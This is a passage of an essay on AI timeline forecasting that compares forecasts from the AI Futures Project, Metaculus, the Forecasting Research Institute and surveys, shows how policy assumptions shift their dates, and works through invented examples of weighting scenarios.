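Some trends have lasted for decades, which suggests that trends are less fragile than the Lucas critique implies. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years on average between 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300, and 2022, when Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion. That growth continued through two oil crises, the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2008. METR's much shorter trend in time horizons continued through a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage.

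Old forecasts based on the growth of computing have also done fairly well. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the brain does, and each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* counts these predictions as surprisingly good for their time. But in 1988 Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. People are also more likely to remember the forecasts that turned out well.

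These trends lasted because people worked to keep them going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Companies also changed direction when they had to. Processor clock speeds rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, then nearly stopped rising because the chips were getting too hot, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster who extended both curves would have been right about transistors but badly wrong about clock speed. AI developers made a similar change when they turned from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models.

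The trend in a broad measure such as the Epoch index may continue through shocks that end a narrower trend, as long as people are free to try other approaches and have the money to do so. They usually keep that freedom after a recession or a failed technique, but they would lose it if governments enforced a law limiting all frontier research. Past shocks to computing are therefore better evidence about the effects of a market crash than about the effects of an international treaty to limit such research.

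Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest assuming, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the time-horizon trend that began in 2019 should continue until about 2033, but the faster pace since 2024 only until about 2029.

### What the published dates assume

In August the AI Futures Project began to condition its forecasts on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters thought this more informative than guessing how likely each possible slowdown was. It also keeps their views on technology separate from their views on politics. But the forecasts still depend on some human choices, because the model's inputs include estimates of how much companies will spend on compute. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted that these estimates dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more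 spending.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI able to do all AI research without people, would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it likely in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition differs slightly from August's, and people could disagree about which slowdowns count as "substantial".

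The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a different kind of condition. In April and May, its panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that. Allowing for the other 20% makes the forecast noticeably later:

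| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The date is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of two separate questions. The experts were also not told what to assume about policy, so someone who expected a long international pause would presumably have given a later date.

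Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, implicitly cover every possible policy. Each forecaster weighs the chances of a treaty, a war or a crash in investment, and the site publishes the combined result. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a median of 2033 early in the year. By July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032, and August 2028 for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI". If the United States and China signed a binding pause tomorrow, the Metaculus dates should move later, but the AI Futures Project's dates should not, because they assume no such pause.

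The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, sets out several paths to 2030 instead of choosing a date. In these paths, progress stalls, continues at its present rate or speeds up sharply. A government can use them to check whether its plans would work in each case, but not to decide which case to spend the most on.

The dates also refer to different achievements:

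| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Assumption about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August (Kokotajlo) | AI inside a leading company fully automates its coding | May 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI inside a leading company can do all AI research | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July | Someone publicly announces a general AI system | October 2032 | Any, unstated |
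| Forecasting Research Institute, spring | Most panellists agree that AGI is on sale | 2050, if before 2100 | Any, unstated |

Under the panel's especially demanding definition, an AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI that automated coding in 2028 could fall far short of that, so the 22 years between the first and last rows don't measure how much the two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress.

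The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and they may have disagreed about whether a government ban on large training runs would count as such a disruption.

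People can agree about near-term AI progress and still give different dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone might expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that they will carry over to other work, although it found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups, all of which had shortened their estimates in recent years, and judged none of them especially reliable.

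### A worked example

A forecaster can combine several scenarios by estimating the chance of a milestone in each one, then weighting it by how likely the scenario is. The following numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Chance of the milestone by 2030 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.3000 |
| Compute growth slows | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0875 |
| Enforced restraint | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
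| Total | | 1.00 | 0.395 |

Now suppose the forecaster learns nothing new about AI but changes her mind about politics. The next table varies the weight on enforced restraint and divides the rest between the other two scenarios in the same proportions as before:

| Weight on restraint | Overall chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 |
| 0.15 | 0.395 |
| 0.30 | 0.334 |
| 0.50 | 0.253 |

Two people who fully agree about the technology could therefore publish 46% and 25%. Forecasters who disagree widely about the technology can also publish the same figure. Another forecaster might expect nobody to restrain AI, give full speed a weight of 0.90, and put the chance of the milestone at 0.42 in that scenario and 0.17 if compute growth slows. His overall figure is also 0.395. If it became clear that AI would advance at full speed, the first forecaster would go up to 0.60 and the second only to 0.42.

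The weights and the chances can also depend on each other. Governments are more likely to restrain AI when it is advancing quickly and frightening people. Suppose fast and slow technical progress are equally likely:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments restrain AI | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without restraint | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone with restraint | 40% | 0% |

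Restraint lowers the chance of the milestone in both columns. Yet the milestone arrives in 36% of all futures where governments restrain AI and 25% of those where they don't, because most restraint happens when progress is fast. Both percentages are correct forecasts, but an official who ignored Grossman's distinction and took them as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that restraint speeds up AI.

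### What a usable forecast should state

A forecast that covered these points might read as follows, again with invented numbers:

> There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 at least one company will have an AI system in internal use that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time. This assumes that the leading company's R&D compute grows at least 2.5-fold a year and that no leading developer halts frontier training for more than three months in total. If compute grows more slowly, the chance is 25%. If governments enforce a longer halt, it is 5%. Customers will probably get access three to nine months after the company does.

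Outsiders could at least estimate each input, so readers can tell whether the forecast still applies. The policy assumption is stated as a number because people could later dispute the meaning of a word such as "substantial". With a limit of three months, the forecast would still apply after OpenAI's 11-day pause and a six-week delay at Anthropic.

The forecaster should also list the evidence that would change her mind, because otherwise she could explain away any result afterward. For example, she might raise the 60% if outside tests showed AI doubling the speed of research at several companies, and lower it if time horizons took more than eight months to double.

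The last sentence of the forecast is there because a company may use a system for months before selling it, or never sell it.

Stating all three probabilities also makes it possible to score the forecast. If governments halt training in 2028 and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster who published only the 60% can say that the forecast was never tested because its condition wasn't met. If she also published the 5%, she can still be scored, because that figure applies when training is halted.
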